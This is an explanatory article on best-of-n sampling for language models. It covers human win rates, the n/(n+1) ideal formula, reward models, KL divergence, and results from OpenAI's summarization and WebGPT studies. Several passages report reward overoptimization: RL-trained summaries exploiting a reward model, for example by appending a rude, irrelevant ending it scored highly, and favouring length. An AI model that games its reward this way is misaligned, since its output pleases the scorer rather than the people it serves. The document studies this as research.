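# How often people prefer best-of-n outputs, and how the rate changes with n

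## What is best-of-n sampling, and what does a human win rate measure?

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better output from a language model without further training. The model, called the base model, generates n outputs for the same prompt, a scoring method ranks them, and the system returns the top one. This works because language models generate text with some randomness, so outputs for the same prompt differ and some are better than others. Researchers also call the method reranking or rejection sampling.

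Best-of-n sampling takes extra computation, since best-of-64 means generating 64 answers and discarding 63. But it requires no retraining, which makes it a convenient baseline for training methods that aim at the same improvement and a convenient way to test the scoring methods themselves. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used it to test scoring methods in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They picked summaries of Reddit posts using several automatic scores, then had people judge whether the picks were good.

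A 20-year-old man has a first date the next day with a girl he met at a festival. They will cycle half an hour to the beach, it is too cool to swim, and he wants to know what to bring and what to do there. Suppose a base model generates four summaries of his post and a scoring model gives each a number (summaries and numbers are both made up):

| Draw | Summary | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nervous about a first date. We're biking to the beach tomorrow: what do I pack, and what do we do once we're there? | 1.3 |
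| B | I got to know a girl at a festival and we danced. | −0.4 |
| C | Any tips for a day at the beach? | 0.3 |
| D | My girlfriend of three years is taking me to the beach. | −1.1 |

Best-of-4 returns summary A. B leaves out the question, C leaves out the date, and D has the wrong girl. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) define best-of-n as drawing y₁, …, yₙ independently from the base model for a prompt x and returning the y with the largest score r(x, y).

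The pick depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling all four scores, or adding ten to each, still leaves A on top. The summaries also have to differ, or there is nothing to choose between. A setting called temperature controls how random a language model's output is, and at temperature zero all four summaries would be identical.

### Selector, judge and opponent

In the example, the scoring model is the selector, which picks the winner from the n outputs. A person could do the same job by reading all four summaries. If someone else then compares A with another summary of the post and decides which is better, that person is the judge and the other summary is the opponent. Readers need to know the selector, the judge and the opponent to interpret a percentage such as "people preferred it 70% of the time".

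The selector and the judge are easy to confuse because the selector is typically a model trained to predict what judges will prefer. If the same model did both jobs, A would always beat B, C and D because it was picked for having the highest score, and the comparison would test nothing. Human comparisons are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold" model as the judge instead of people. They still used a separate model as the selector, a proxy trained on labels from the gold model. They then optimized outputs against the proxy and tracked how the gold model's score changed.

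The win rate depends just as much on what the output is compared with. If 100 readers each compare summary A with a fresh sample from the base model, perhaps 75 will prefer A. If they compare the same summary with the one the young man wrote himself, the number might be 60, because he knows what he wanted to ask. If they compare it with a larger model's output, the number might be 38.

Only the comparison with a single draw isolates the effect of selection. A 60% win rate against human-written text could mean that picking one of four outputs helped a great deal, or that the base model already won 58% of the time without selection. Even "a single output from the base model" is ambiguous, since an output at temperature zero can differ in quality from a random draw at a higher temperature.

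Real evaluations vary in both what the outputs are compared against and who judges them. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-based web browser, then had a selector pick the best of 4, 16 or 64 answers. They compared the best-of-64 answers with single draws, with answers people had written using the same browser, and with the highest-voted answers on Reddit. For the Reddit comparison, they also hired new judges and gave them much shorter instructions.

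### What a reward score means

The selector is usually a reward model, which assigns each output a single number and learns to do so from human comparisons. Researchers collect pairs of outputs for the same prompt and ask people which of the two is better. Stiennon and colleagues then took a language model that they had already fine-tuned on summaries, added a layer that outputs one number, and trained the result on the comparisons. The training rests on an assumption: the difference between two scores determines how likely people are to prefer one output to the other. For summaries A and C,

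P(people prefer A to C) = σ(r(A) − r(C)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, or logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The assumption is called the Bradley–Terry model (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024, *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*).

Summary A scored 1.3 and summary C scored 0.3, a difference of 1. Since σ(1) is about 0.73, the reward model predicts that people prefer A to C 73% of the time. Differences of 0, 2 and 3 give 50%, 88% and 95%. The imaginary readers' win rates above fit the same scale. If equal numbers of the fresh draws were as good as A, B, C and D, the predicted win rates against them would be 50%, 85%, 73% and 92%, which average to 75%. The 60% win rate against the young man's own summary corresponds to a score 0.4 higher, and the 38% against the larger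 model to a score 0.5 lower.

Training tries to reduce a quantity called the loss. Each pair in the training data adds −log σ(d) to it, where d is the score of the output the person preferred minus the score of the other. With the scores in the table, the pair A and C adds 0.31 to the loss if the person preferred A, and 1.31 if they preferred C. Training raises the scores of preferred outputs and lowers those of rejected ones, with the strongest push on pairs where the model scored the rejected output much higher. Nakano and colleagues also kept pairs that people found equally good and labelled them as a 50% preference, which pulls the two scores together.

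The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged 0. The size of the differences affects the predicted win rate, but not which output is picked. Doubling every score would leave A on top but raise its predicted win rate from 73% to 88%. A reward model can therefore rank outputs well and still predict win rates badly.

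The Bradley–Terry assumption can also fail, and Gui and colleagues say it is not obvious when it holds. For example, a single score per output cannot represent a cycle in which most people prefer A to C, most prefer C to B, and most prefer B to A.

### Counting preferences

The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the picked output, with each tie counted as half a win. In a human win rate, the judges are people. Suppose they make one comparison for each of 100 posts, prefer the picked summary in 60, prefer the opponent in 25, and find the two equally good in 15. The win rate is 67.5%. Dropping the ties would give 71% (60 out of 85), and counting them as losses would give 60%, so how ties are counted can by itself change a result by several points.

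Beirami and colleagues count a tie as half a win, as do Nakano and colleagues. Gui and colleagues count a tie as a full win, which makes no difference in their case because they assume that no two outputs score the same. When ties count as half, a model compared with itself has a win rate of 50%, so a win rate of 50% against a single draw means that selection gave no improvement.

A win rate measures how often people prefer one output to another, not how much they prefer it. A method whose summaries are always slightly better could reach 100% with careful judges, while one whose summaries are far better half the time and slightly worse the other half would get 50%. People judging WebGPT's answers could rate one "better" or "much better", but a win rate counts both as wins.

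This is less of a defect than it sounds. Gui and colleagues point out that comparisons show only the order of outputs, so many reward scales fit the same judgments. The average reward depends on which of these scales is used, but the win rate is the same on all of them.

Win odds are the win rate divided by one minus the win rate, so a 75% win rate is 3 to 1. Odds make differences near the top of the scale easier to see, since 98% is 49 to 1 and 99% is 99 to 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward score difference of d predicts win odds of e^d to 1, so a difference of 1 predicts odds of about 2.7 to 1. Across a set of prompts this relationship is only approximate, because the win rate is an average of probabilities, and the average score difference may not predict the same win rate.

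People also disagree about which output is better. The agreement rate is how often two judges give the same verdict on the same pair. Two judges who flipped coins would agree half the time. The agreement rate also depends on how ties are counted, and the two OpenAI teams counted them differently. Say two judges look at the same 100 pairs. They agree on 70, give opposite verdicts on 20, and on the remaining 10 one has a preference while the other is neutral. Stiennon and colleagues excluded any comparison in which either judge was indifferent, which gives 70 out of 90, or 78%. Nakano and colleagues counted a neutral verdict against a non-neutral one as half an agreement, which gives 75%.

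### Distance from the base model

As n grows, the picked outputs become less typical of what the base model generates. The usual measure of this drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It compares the probability that best-of-n returns an output with the probability that the base model generates it in a single draw. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, taken over the outputs that best-of-n returns.

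Beirami and colleagues give a toy example in which a model can generate only two outputs, one good and one bad, each with probability 1/2. Best-of-4 returns the bad output only if all four draws are bad, which happens 1 time in 16. The probability of the good output therefore rises from 1/2 to 15/16, and that of the bad output falls from 1/2 to 1/16. The distance between the two distributions is the average of the logarithms of the new-to-old probability ratios, weighted by the new probabilities. It is 0.46 nats with natural logarithms, or 0.66 bits with base-2 logarithms.

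For a real language model, where any particular output is very unlikely, the divergence is close to log n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which earlier papers treated as exact, is an upper bound. In the toy case it gives 0.64 nats, while the actual divergence is 0.46. A small divergence suggests that best-of-n sampling keeps most of the base model's other abilities, but it doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. Gui and colleagues warn that two methods with the same divergence can produce quite different text.

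The formula gives 0.6 nats for n = 4, 3.2 for n = 64 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. By this measure, going from 64 draws to 1,000 is a slightly bigger step than going from 4 to 64, but the formula doesn't measure how much more often people prefer the output as n grows. If the selector and the judge ranked outputs identically, without noise or ties, the best-of-n output would beat a fresh draw n/(n+1) of the time. This ideal win rate is 98.5% at n = 64, or win odds of 64 to 1. In human comparisons, people preferred WebGPT's best-of-64 answers to single draws 68% of the time, or about 2 to 1.

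## Why is the ideal win rate n/(n+1), and what does the formula assume?

Suppose the base model writes four summaries of the young man's post and the selector picks the best one. The base model then writes a fifth, and a judge who ranks summaries exactly as the selector does compares it with the selector's pick. All five summaries come from the same model and prompt, so each is equally likely to be the best. One time in five, the fifth summary is the best and wins. The other four times, the best is among the first four, so the selector picks it and it wins. Best-of-4 therefore wins 4/5 of the time, or 80%, against a single new summary.

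The same argument works for any n. Among n + 1 draws, the fresh one is the best with probability 1/(n+1), so the picked output wins with probability n/(n+1), or odds of n to 1. Beirami and colleagues explain the formula the same way, with the selector having n chances to hold the best output and the opponent having one.

The ideal win rate doesn't depend on how much the outputs differ in quality. If all five summaries were nearly identical, the best of the first four would still beat the fifth 80% of the time, provided the judge could see the tiny differences. Gui and colleagues prove that the win rate is n/(n+1) for every prompt, so the average over easy and hard prompts is also n/(n+1).

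| n | Ideal win rate | Win odds | KL formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 66.7% | 2 to 1 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 80% | 4 to 1 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 88.9% | 8 to 1 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 16 to 1 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 64 to 1 | 3.17 |
| 256 | 99.6% | 256 to 1 | 4.55 |

Most of the gain in win rate comes from the first few draws. Going from 1 draw to 4 adds 30 percentage points, while going from 64 to 256 adds about 1, although the odds of winning quadruple both times. A 90% win rate takes 9 draws, 99% takes 99 and 99.9% takes 999.

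The formula also follows from treating the win rate as an average percentile. An output's percentile is the share of the base model's outputs that it beats, which is also its chance of beating a fresh draw. The win rate of any method against the base model is therefore the average percentile of its outputs. A single draw is equally likely to land at any percentile between 0 and 1. The best of n draws lands below some level t only if all n do, which happens with probability tⁿ. The average percentile of the best of n draws, and so its win rate, is therefore n/(n+1).

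A best-of-4 summary ranks on average at the 80th percentile of the base model's summaries, and only 1 in 16 falls below the median. These percentiles compare an output only with others from the same model, so even a 98th-percentile answer may be wrong if the model has no information about the topic.

### Doubling n

The same argument applies when both outputs are selected. If one system returns the best of n draws and another returns the best of m separate draws from the same model, the best of all n + m draws is in the first system's pool with probability n/(n+m), and the system that has it wins. Best-of-64 therefore beats best-of-16 in 80% of comparisons, as often as best-of-4 beats a single draw.

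If one system uses 2n draws and the other uses n, the first wins 2n/(2n + n) of the time, which is 2/3 at any n. For example, best-of-2 beats a single draw as often as best-of-128 beats best-of-64.

The gains in the table nearly vanish at large n because the opponent is a single draw, which best-of-64 and best-of-128 both beat almost every time. In 1,000 comparisons with single draws, best-of-64 should win about 985 and best-of-128 about 992, a difference that chance could easily hide. In 1,000 comparisons between the two systems, best-of-128 should win about 667, well above the 500 expected if they were evenly matched.

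The ideal win rates also fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Best-of-n beats best-of-m with probability n/(n+m) = σ(log n − log m), so best-of-n behaves like an output with a score of log n. Each doubling of n adds log 2, about 0.69, to that score and doubles the odds of winning. Best-of-8 beats best-of-4, and best-of-4 beats best-of-2, at odds of 2 to 1, so best-of-8 beats best-of-2 at 4 to 1. Under ideal conditions, increasing n always raises the win rate, but each further gain of log 2 in the score takes twice as many additional draws as the last.

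### Where the KL formula comes from

The last column of the table gives log n − (n − 1)/n, the usual formula for how far best-of-n moves from the base model in KL divergence. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (Hilton and Gao, 2022) treats this divergence as a measure of how much optimization the selector has done.

If an output is at percentile u, best-of-n returns it n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as often as the base model does. Best-of-n returns the output when one of the n draws is that output and the other n − 1 rank below it. Any of the n draws can be that output, which gives the factor of n, and the others all rank below it with probability uⁿ⁻¹. With n = 4, outputs at the very top become 4 times as common, and outputs at the median become half as common.

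Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the picked outputs gives the KL divergence. The logarithm is log n + (n − 1)·log u, and log u averages −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 8 this is 2.08 − 0.88 = 1.2 nats.

The derivation assumes that the base model never generates the same output twice. If two of four draws are identical, the selector has only three distinct options and can't shift the distribution as far, so the divergence formula is only an upper bound. In Beirami and colleagues' example with one good and one bad output, the formula keeps growing with n, but the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, because selection can at most return the good output every time.

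How much this matters depends on the prompt. Beirami and colleagues show that if no single output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 64 and δ of one in a million, that is less than 0.01 nats. Long answers to open questions easily meet this condition, but short factual answers may not. When Google's Gemma 9B model was given prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already quite inaccurate at around 20 draws.

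Papers that plotted win rates against the drift given by the formula overstated the drift, so best-of-n's real trade-off between win rate and drift was at least as good as they reported. More recent work, such as *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), uses the formula as an upper bound on drift.

### Can another method win more often for the same drift?

If the selector's ranking is correct, other methods can beat the base model only slightly more often than best-of-n does at the same KL divergence. Gui and colleagues worked out the highest win rate any method can reach at a given KL divergence. The optimal method multiplies the probability of each output by a factor proportional to e^(cu), where u is the output's percentile and c controls how strongly the method favours good outputs. Best-of-n uses a factor proportional to uⁿ⁻¹ instead. The two curves are similar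 enough in shape that best-of-n's win rate is always within one percentage point of the optimum.

Best-of-n falls furthest short of the optimal method at n = 2, where it wins 66.7% of the time with a divergence of 0.19 nats. Gui and colleagues' formulas give the optimal method a win rate of about 67.6% at the same divergence. At n = 4, the win rates are 80% for best-of-n and about 80.4% for the optimal method. Best-of-2 almost never returns the worst outputs and makes the best ones twice as common. At the same divergence, the optimal method returns the worst outputs at about a quarter of their original rate and makes the best ones about 2.5 times as common.

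*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that gets even closer to the optimum by making the number of draws random. It takes a number from a Poisson distribution, adds one so that there is always at least one draw, and runs ordinary best-of-n with the result as n. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as percentiles are, the method's KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average score. Ordinary best-of-n is already less than one point below the optimal win rate, so the method is mostly of theoretical interest as a way to raise win rates.

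This near-optimality applies to win rate. The optimum for average reward score is different, and it depends on the scale of the scores as well as their order. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that best-of-n approaches that optimum only under simplifying assumptions, and may not come close with a finite number of draws.

Best-of-n isn't optimal in computation either. Beirami and colleagues compare it with rewind-and-repeat, which generates outputs one at a time and stops at the first whose score passes a threshold. If 40% of draws pass, rewind-and-repeat needs 2.5 draws on average, and its output wins 80% of the time because it beats the 60% of draws that fail and half of those that pass. Best-of-4 needs 4 draws for the same win rate. But rewind-and-repeat moves further from the base model (0.92 nats, against 0.64 for best-of-4), and its figures require knowing the score at which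 the top 40% begins for each prompt.

### What happens when outputs tie

Take Beirami and colleagues' two-output example again, but this time compute the win rate. Half of the base model's outputs are good, half are bad, and the judge sees no difference between two good outputs or two bad ones. With n = 2, the picked output is good unless both draws are bad, so it is good 3/4 of the time. The opponent is good half the time. Out of every 8 comparisons, on average:

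- in 3, the picked output is good and the opponent is bad, so the picked output wins;
- in 3, both are good, and in 1, both are bad, so they tie;
- in 1, the picked output is bad and the opponent is good, so the picked output loses.

At n = 2, three wins and four half-wins make 5 out of 8, or 62.5%, compared with 66.7% under the formula. At n = 4, the win rate is 71.9%, compared with 80%. The win rate never passes 75%, however many outputs the base model generates, because even a system that always returns a good output ties in half of its comparisons.

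The selector and the judge make no mistakes here, but no output can be better than "good". The 2/3 rule for doubling n fails for the same reason. Best-of-2 beats a single draw 62.5% of the time, best-of-4 beats best-of-2 59.4% of the time, and best-of-8 beats best-of-4 only 52.9% of the time.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, point out that answers to reasoning tasks often have only two levels of quality, correct and incorrect. If the base model answers correctly a share p of the time, the win rate can't exceed 1 − p/2. The maximum is 95% for a model that is right 10% of the time and 55% for one that is right 90% of the time. In the second case, a 55% win rate would mean that best-of-n had removed every error. A win rate near 50% can therefore come from a useless selector or from a base model that was already right almost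 every time.

In such cases, the win rate depends heavily on how evaluators count ties. At n = 2, the same 8 comparisons (3 wins, 4 ties and 1 loss) give 37.5% if ties count as losses and 87.5% if they count as wins. Gui and colleagues prove that n/(n+1) always lies between these two rates when outputs can repeat. Dropping the ties gives 75%, which is above the formula's 66.7%. Beirami and colleagues prove that n/(n+1) is an upper limit when ties count as half a win.

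For long outputs, exact repeats are too rare to matter much. If no output has more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of being generated, Beirami and colleagues' bound implies that repeats lower the win rate by at most 3.2 percentage points at n = 64. But a judge can also find two different summaries equally good, and the bound doesn't cover those ties.

### What the formula assumes

Whitaker (2024), in a post for the research lab Answer.AI, uses best-of-4 to show how much selection could help. Two systems use the same text-to-image model. System A generates one image and shows it, while system B generates four and shows the best. A viewer will prefer B's image 80% of the time, and Whitaker notes that a 5% improvement in win rate would be a good result for a new image model.

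Whitaker explains that B reaches 80% only if it picks the one of the four that the viewer would like most. If B shows one of the four at random, its win rate falls to 50%, despite four times the work. The 80% is calculated for a picker who shares the viewer's taste, and Whitaker didn't measure it with real viewers. The same assumption applies to larger n. The original version of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, used a model called CLIP to choose among 256 candidates by how well each image matched the text. The formula gives 99.6% for n = 256, but only for a viewer who ranks images exactly as CLIP does.

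Altogether, the formula needs five conditions:

1. The n draws are independent.
2. No two outputs tie.
3. The selector and the judge rank outputs in the same order.
4. The judge applies that ranking without error.
5. The opponent is a single fresh draw from the same base model, with the same prompt and settings.

The independence assumption is easy to overlook because the formula uses only the number of draws, not how different they are. If a system generates one summary and copies it three times, n is nominally 4 but the win rate is 50%. Dependence can also raise the win rate. Suppose a system could draw one output from the better half of the base model's range and one from the worse half. It would always pick the output from the better half, where the average percentile is 75, so it would win 75% of the time with two draws instead of 66.7%. Asking a model for several deliberately different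 answers might raise or lower the win rate, depending on whether the variety brings better or worse answers.

The third condition depends only on the order of the scores, so Sriraman and Block measure a selector's error by how often it and the judge disagree about which of two base-model outputs is better, counting half an error when only one of them rates the two as tied. Real selectors disagree with people, and people disagree with one another, which lowers the win rate in human evaluations. An unusually good selector can't make up for this, because the most it can do is pick the judge's favourite among the n outputs, which beats a fresh draw n/(n+1) of the time if the judge is consistent.

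The formula also assumes that the opponent is a new sample, separate from the n outputs. Suppose an evaluator saves money by comparing the best of four summaries with a random one of the same four. A quarter of the time the two are the same summary, which counts as half a win, and the rest of the time the best one wins. The win rate is then 87.5% instead of 80%. Similarly, comparing the best of eight summaries with the best of the first four gives 75% instead of 66.7%, because half the time the best of the eight is among the first four.

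The formula doesn't apply when the opponent's answers come from another source. Whitaker also ran best-of-10 on text, using a reward model to select among answers from Meta's Llama 3 8B and testing the results on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by a language model. Llama's win rate rose from 20.5% to 29.0%. The formula gives 90.9% for n = 10, but that is the ideal rate against another single answer from Llama, and the opponent in this benchmark was GPT-4 Turbo, a much stronger model. If every answer from the stronger model were better than every answer from Llama, the win rate would be zero at any n.

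## What did people prefer in the summarization experiments?

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues ran the first detailed study of how human preference changes with n. Their GPT-3-era models are small by today's standards, but the design is still useful because it varied both n and the selector while keeping the base model the same.

The team had fine-tuned the base model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, on Reddit posts that included a TL;DR, a short summary by the post's writer. For the best-of-n experiment, the model wrote up to 2,048 summaries of a post at temperature 0.7, and a selector picked one. Paid labelers then judged the picks.

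The team tried four selectors. One was ROUGE, a standard automatic measure of how many words a summary shares with a human-written one. The other three were reward models. One had 6.7 billion parameters, another had 1.3 billion, and the third was an earlier version of the 1.3-billion model, trained on about 75% as much data.

ROUGE and the reward models use different scales, but this doesn't matter here because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores.

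### ROUGE peaked sooner and lower

With ROUGE as the selector, the human preference rate peaked at a smaller n than with any of the reward models, and the peak was substantially lower. After the peak, labelers preferred the selected summaries less often as n increased.

The ideal formula has no peak. Going from 1 draw to 2,048 takes eleven doublings, and each time the pick from the larger pool should beat the pick from the smaller one in two out of three comparisons. A selector past its peak falls far short of that rate, because people like its picks less after each doubling.

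Stiennon and colleagues write only that ROUGE "appears" to peak sooner. Their caution is reasonable, because each point on the curve is a win rate estimated from a limited number of human comparisons. With 500 comparisons, a true rate of 60% could easily be measured as 56% or 64%, which is enough to move the peak from one value of n to the next. The large gap in quality between ROUGE and the reward models is more reliable than the exact n at which a curve peaks.

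ROUGE even had an advantage, since it was computed using a human-written summary of each post, while the reward models were given only the post and the candidate. But counting shared words is a crude way to use the human summary. Suppose the young man going to the beach had summarized his post as "First date at the beach tomorrow. What should I bring?" The summary "First date at the beach cancelled. What should I do?" shares eight of his ten words but is wrong. "Taking someone new to the seaside. Any packing suggestions?" is a fair summary, though the only word it shares with his is "the".

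The team also checked how often labelers preferred the summary with the higher ROUGE score in a pair. They did so about 57% of the time for pairs written by supervised models like the base model, compared with 50% for guessing. The rate fell to about 50% for pairs written by a model that the team had trained further on human feedback. For those pairs, the probability that the supervised model assigned to each summary predicted the labelers' preferences no better than ROUGE did, but the reward models' scores still predicted them 62% of the time.

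ROUGE was therefore slightly better than chance at separating bad summaries from decent ones, but it couldn't separate decent ones from good ones. This probably explains part of its early peak, because a larger pool contains more decent summaries, and the result then depends more on choosing well among them.

The reward models were better at detecting small changes in meaning. When the team swapped people's roles in human-written summaries, so that the girl in the beach story became the one asking for advice, the 6.7-billion-parameter model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time and the 1.3-billion-parameter model did so 92.9% of the time. In another test, labelers improved summaries with minimal edits. The larger model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time and the smaller one 79.4%, close to the 84.1% of the time that a separate group of people preferred it.

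Doubling the training data made the reward models about 1.1 percentage points more accurate at predicting labelers' choices, and doubling the model's size added about 1.8 points. At that rate, training on 75% as much data would make the earlier version only about half a point less accurate. Even this version reached a higher peak than ROUGE.

### Who the judges were

*learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's own account of the project, describes how the team hired about 80 contractors to evaluate summaries and paid them by the hour rather than per summary. The researchers trained them, answered their questions in a shared chat room and held video calls with them. In an earlier project, labelers had often given high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were average, which made the resulting models worse. This time the researchers kept checking how often the contractors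 agreed with them.

The close supervision makes the judgments more consistent, but it also makes the judges less like ordinary Reddit readers. In *on learning to summarize*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist raised a related concern about the models the team had trained with reinforcement learning. As far as he could tell, the people who judged the final summaries were the same people whose preferences had trained the reward model. He thought it unsurprising that they would prefer a model tuned to their preferences over one that wasn't.

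The concern also applies to best-of-n. The reward models were trained on labelers' choices and ROUGE was not, so part of the reward models' lead may reflect this group's tastes. But training the selector on the judges' own preferences helps when testing the ideal formula, because the formula assumes that selector and judge rank outputs in the same order. If the reward models fell short of the formula's predictions even with these judges, they would probably fall further short with other judges.

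### A random draw is not the model's best single summary

Best-of-1, the baseline for measuring any gain from selection, is one random draw at temperature 0.7. The base model can do better in a single attempt at temperature 0, which Stiennon and colleagues used in their final evaluations because it outperformed sampling.

A win rate against a random draw therefore overstates how much best-of-n improves on what a sensible user would otherwise get. Suppose, with made-up figures, that people prefer the best-of-n summary to a random draw 70% of the time and the temperature-0 summary to a random draw 60% of the time. These are odds of 2.33 to 1 and 1.5 to 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would then prefer best-of-n to the temperature-0 summary at odds of 2.33/1.5, or about 1.56 to 1, which is a win rate of 61%. Nearly half of the apparent gain over 50% disappears when best-of-n is compared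 with the temperature-0 summary, which requires no extra draws.

A random draw is the right baseline for measuring the effect of selection, but deciding whether 2,048 draws are worth generating requires a comparison with the temperature-0 summary.

### Longer summaries

The labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models the team trained by reinforcement learning learned to write summaries of the maximum length allowed. OpenAI reports that labelers preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 70% of the time, and 65% after the team controlled for length. Length therefore explained about 5 of the model's 20 percentage points above 50%.

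How much of this to discount depends on what the summary is for. A longer summary can include more of the post, and when labelers rated different aspects of quality separately, the models trained on human feedback improved most on coverage. A reader who wants to know what the young man is asking may welcome the detail about cycling to the beach, while someone skimming fifty posts may not.

The 5-point drop comes from models trained by reinforcement learning, but there is reason to expect a length effect in best-of-n as well, because reward models made the selection. Some of the labelers' edits improved a summary by making it shorter. People preferred the shorter version 76.4% of the time, while the 6.7-billion reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, so the model's scores favored length more than people did. With hundreds of candidates, a selector like this can usually find a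 long one, and some of its picks will be longer than people want.

### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

Unlike best-of-n, reinforcement learning changes the base model itself. The model writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring summaries more likely. Stiennon and colleagues did this with an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization), and the quantity they maximized was

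r(x, y) − β · log [ P_trained(y | x) / P_base(y | x) ].

The first term is the reward model's score for summary y of post x. The second is a penalty for summaries that the trained model writes more often than the base model does. If β is 0.1, a summary that training has made 100 times as likely loses 0.46 points. Averaged over the trained model's summaries, the penalty is β times the KL divergence from the base model. Lowering β gives the score more weight relative to the penalty.

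Optimizing harder, with a larger n in best-of-n or a smaller β in PPO, raises the average reward. Stiennon and colleagues found that when the two methods reached the same average reward, people judged their summaries to be of similar quality, but they don't give the data for this result. The best-of-n summaries stayed closer to the base model in KL divergence.

Best-of-n can't move very far from the base model. By the usual formula, its KL divergence from that model is at most 6.6 nats at n = 2,048, and each further doubling of n adds less than 0.7. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, its divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

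Gao and colleagues' experiments, which used a model as judge instead of people, broadly support the earlier comparison. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, but the two methods looked more alike when the researchers compared the proxy's score with the gold model's score. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger increase in the proxy score to match best-of-n's gold score, but later reached a higher peak gold score. The researchers concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimization between different methods.

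If the two methods are similar at equal reward, the team's reinforcement learning results suggest roughly how well best-of-n could do with these reward models. People preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model about ten times its size. People should prefer best-of-n summaries with the same average reward to the human-written ones at a rate of about 61% too, although reaching that reward might take a great many samples, and the different sampling temperatures could change the figure.

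Both methods need a reward model first. Training the 6.7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning then took about 320 GPU-days, but the trained model only has to write one summary per post, while best-of-2,048 has to write 2,048.

### The reinforcement learning curve that collapses

Stiennon and colleagues also published a plot in which human preference rises, peaks and then falls steeply as optimization continues. The plot shows results from reinforcement learning, though readers often mistake them for best-of-n results. The team trained a series of models with different values of β against an earlier version of the reward model, then asked labelers to compare the models' summaries with the human-written ones.

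Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, people liked the summaries less even though the reward model predicted they would like them more, and eventually summaries with higher scores tended to be worse. OpenAI notes that the best summaries had a predicted reward around the 99th percentile of the human-written ones. Beyond that point, the reward model was scoring text unlike almost all of its training data.

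In one post, a 28-year-old man asked whether he was too old to take up gymnastics. A heavily optimized summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended with a profane demand for a policy change, unrelated to his question. As nostalgebraist noticed, other summaries had the same rude ending, so the reward model apparently scored it highly.

Best-of-n is very unlikely to fail in this way. The most extreme of these models had a KL divergence of about 250 from the base model, and best-of-n would need at least 10¹⁰⁹ draws to move that far. Reinforcement learning can train a model to consistently write sentences that the base model would almost never produce. Best-of-n can return such a sentence only if it appears among the n draws. Selecting by ROUGE still made summaries worse past a certain point, but it did so by picking the wrong ones from those the base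 model had written.

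## What did people prefer in the WebGPT experiments?

A year after the summarization study, Nakano and colleagues tried best-of-n on a harder task. Their WebGPT models answered open-ended questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5) in about a paragraph, with references to web pages. The models date from 2021 and are much weaker than current ones.

WebGPT answers a question by sending text commands to a simple browser to run a Bing search, click a link, scroll, or quote a passage. At each step it gets only the current page and a short summary of its progress. When it stops browsing, or after 100 actions, it writes an answer from the passages it has quoted. One test question asked why we decided that certain words were "bad". The best-of-64 answer explained that each word has its own history, and that bad words tend to concern bodily functions or insult groups of people.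 The model had quoted five passages from three websites, but the answer cited only two of the passages, both from the same Vermont Public Radio page.

One draw is therefore a whole browsing session plus an answer. Best-of-64 means 64 separate sessions, in which the model may search for different things and visit different pages.

For the base model, the team fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with the same browser. To select among its answers, they used a reward model of the same size, trained on about 16,000 human comparisons, which scored each answer together with its references. They tried n = 4, 16 and 64.

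### Ten minutes per comparison

Judges took about ten minutes on average to compare two answers. In the full procedure, a judge read the first answer and its references, rated how trustworthy the sources were, and marked how well the references supported each claim. The judge then did the same for the second answer, compared the two on points such as coherence and unsupported information, and gave an overall verdict. For most of the project, the team required all of these steps in only a tenth of comparisons, and just the overall verdict in the rest.

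The judges decided whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim. They didn't check the facts independently, because that would have been difficult and subjective. An answer could therefore win by citing a trustworthy-looking page that was wrong. Nakano and colleagues warn that this rewards models for picking references that judges find convincing, even if those references don't reflect the evidence fairly.

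The WebGPT team hired 56 contractors, most of them with a university degree, and the five most active produced about half of the data. Even with detailed instructions, two contractors comparing the same pair of answers agreed only 73% of the time.

Careful judging is slow, so precise win rates take many hours to measure. Measuring a win rate of 68% with a standard error of 2 percentage points takes about 540 comparisons, or 90 hours of work, and the team would have to repeat this for every value of n.

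### Best-of-64 against a single answer

People preferred the best-of-64 output 68% of the time, which is odds of about 2.1 to 1. An ideal selector would win 98.5% of the time with 64 draws, and would need just over two draws to win 68% of the time.

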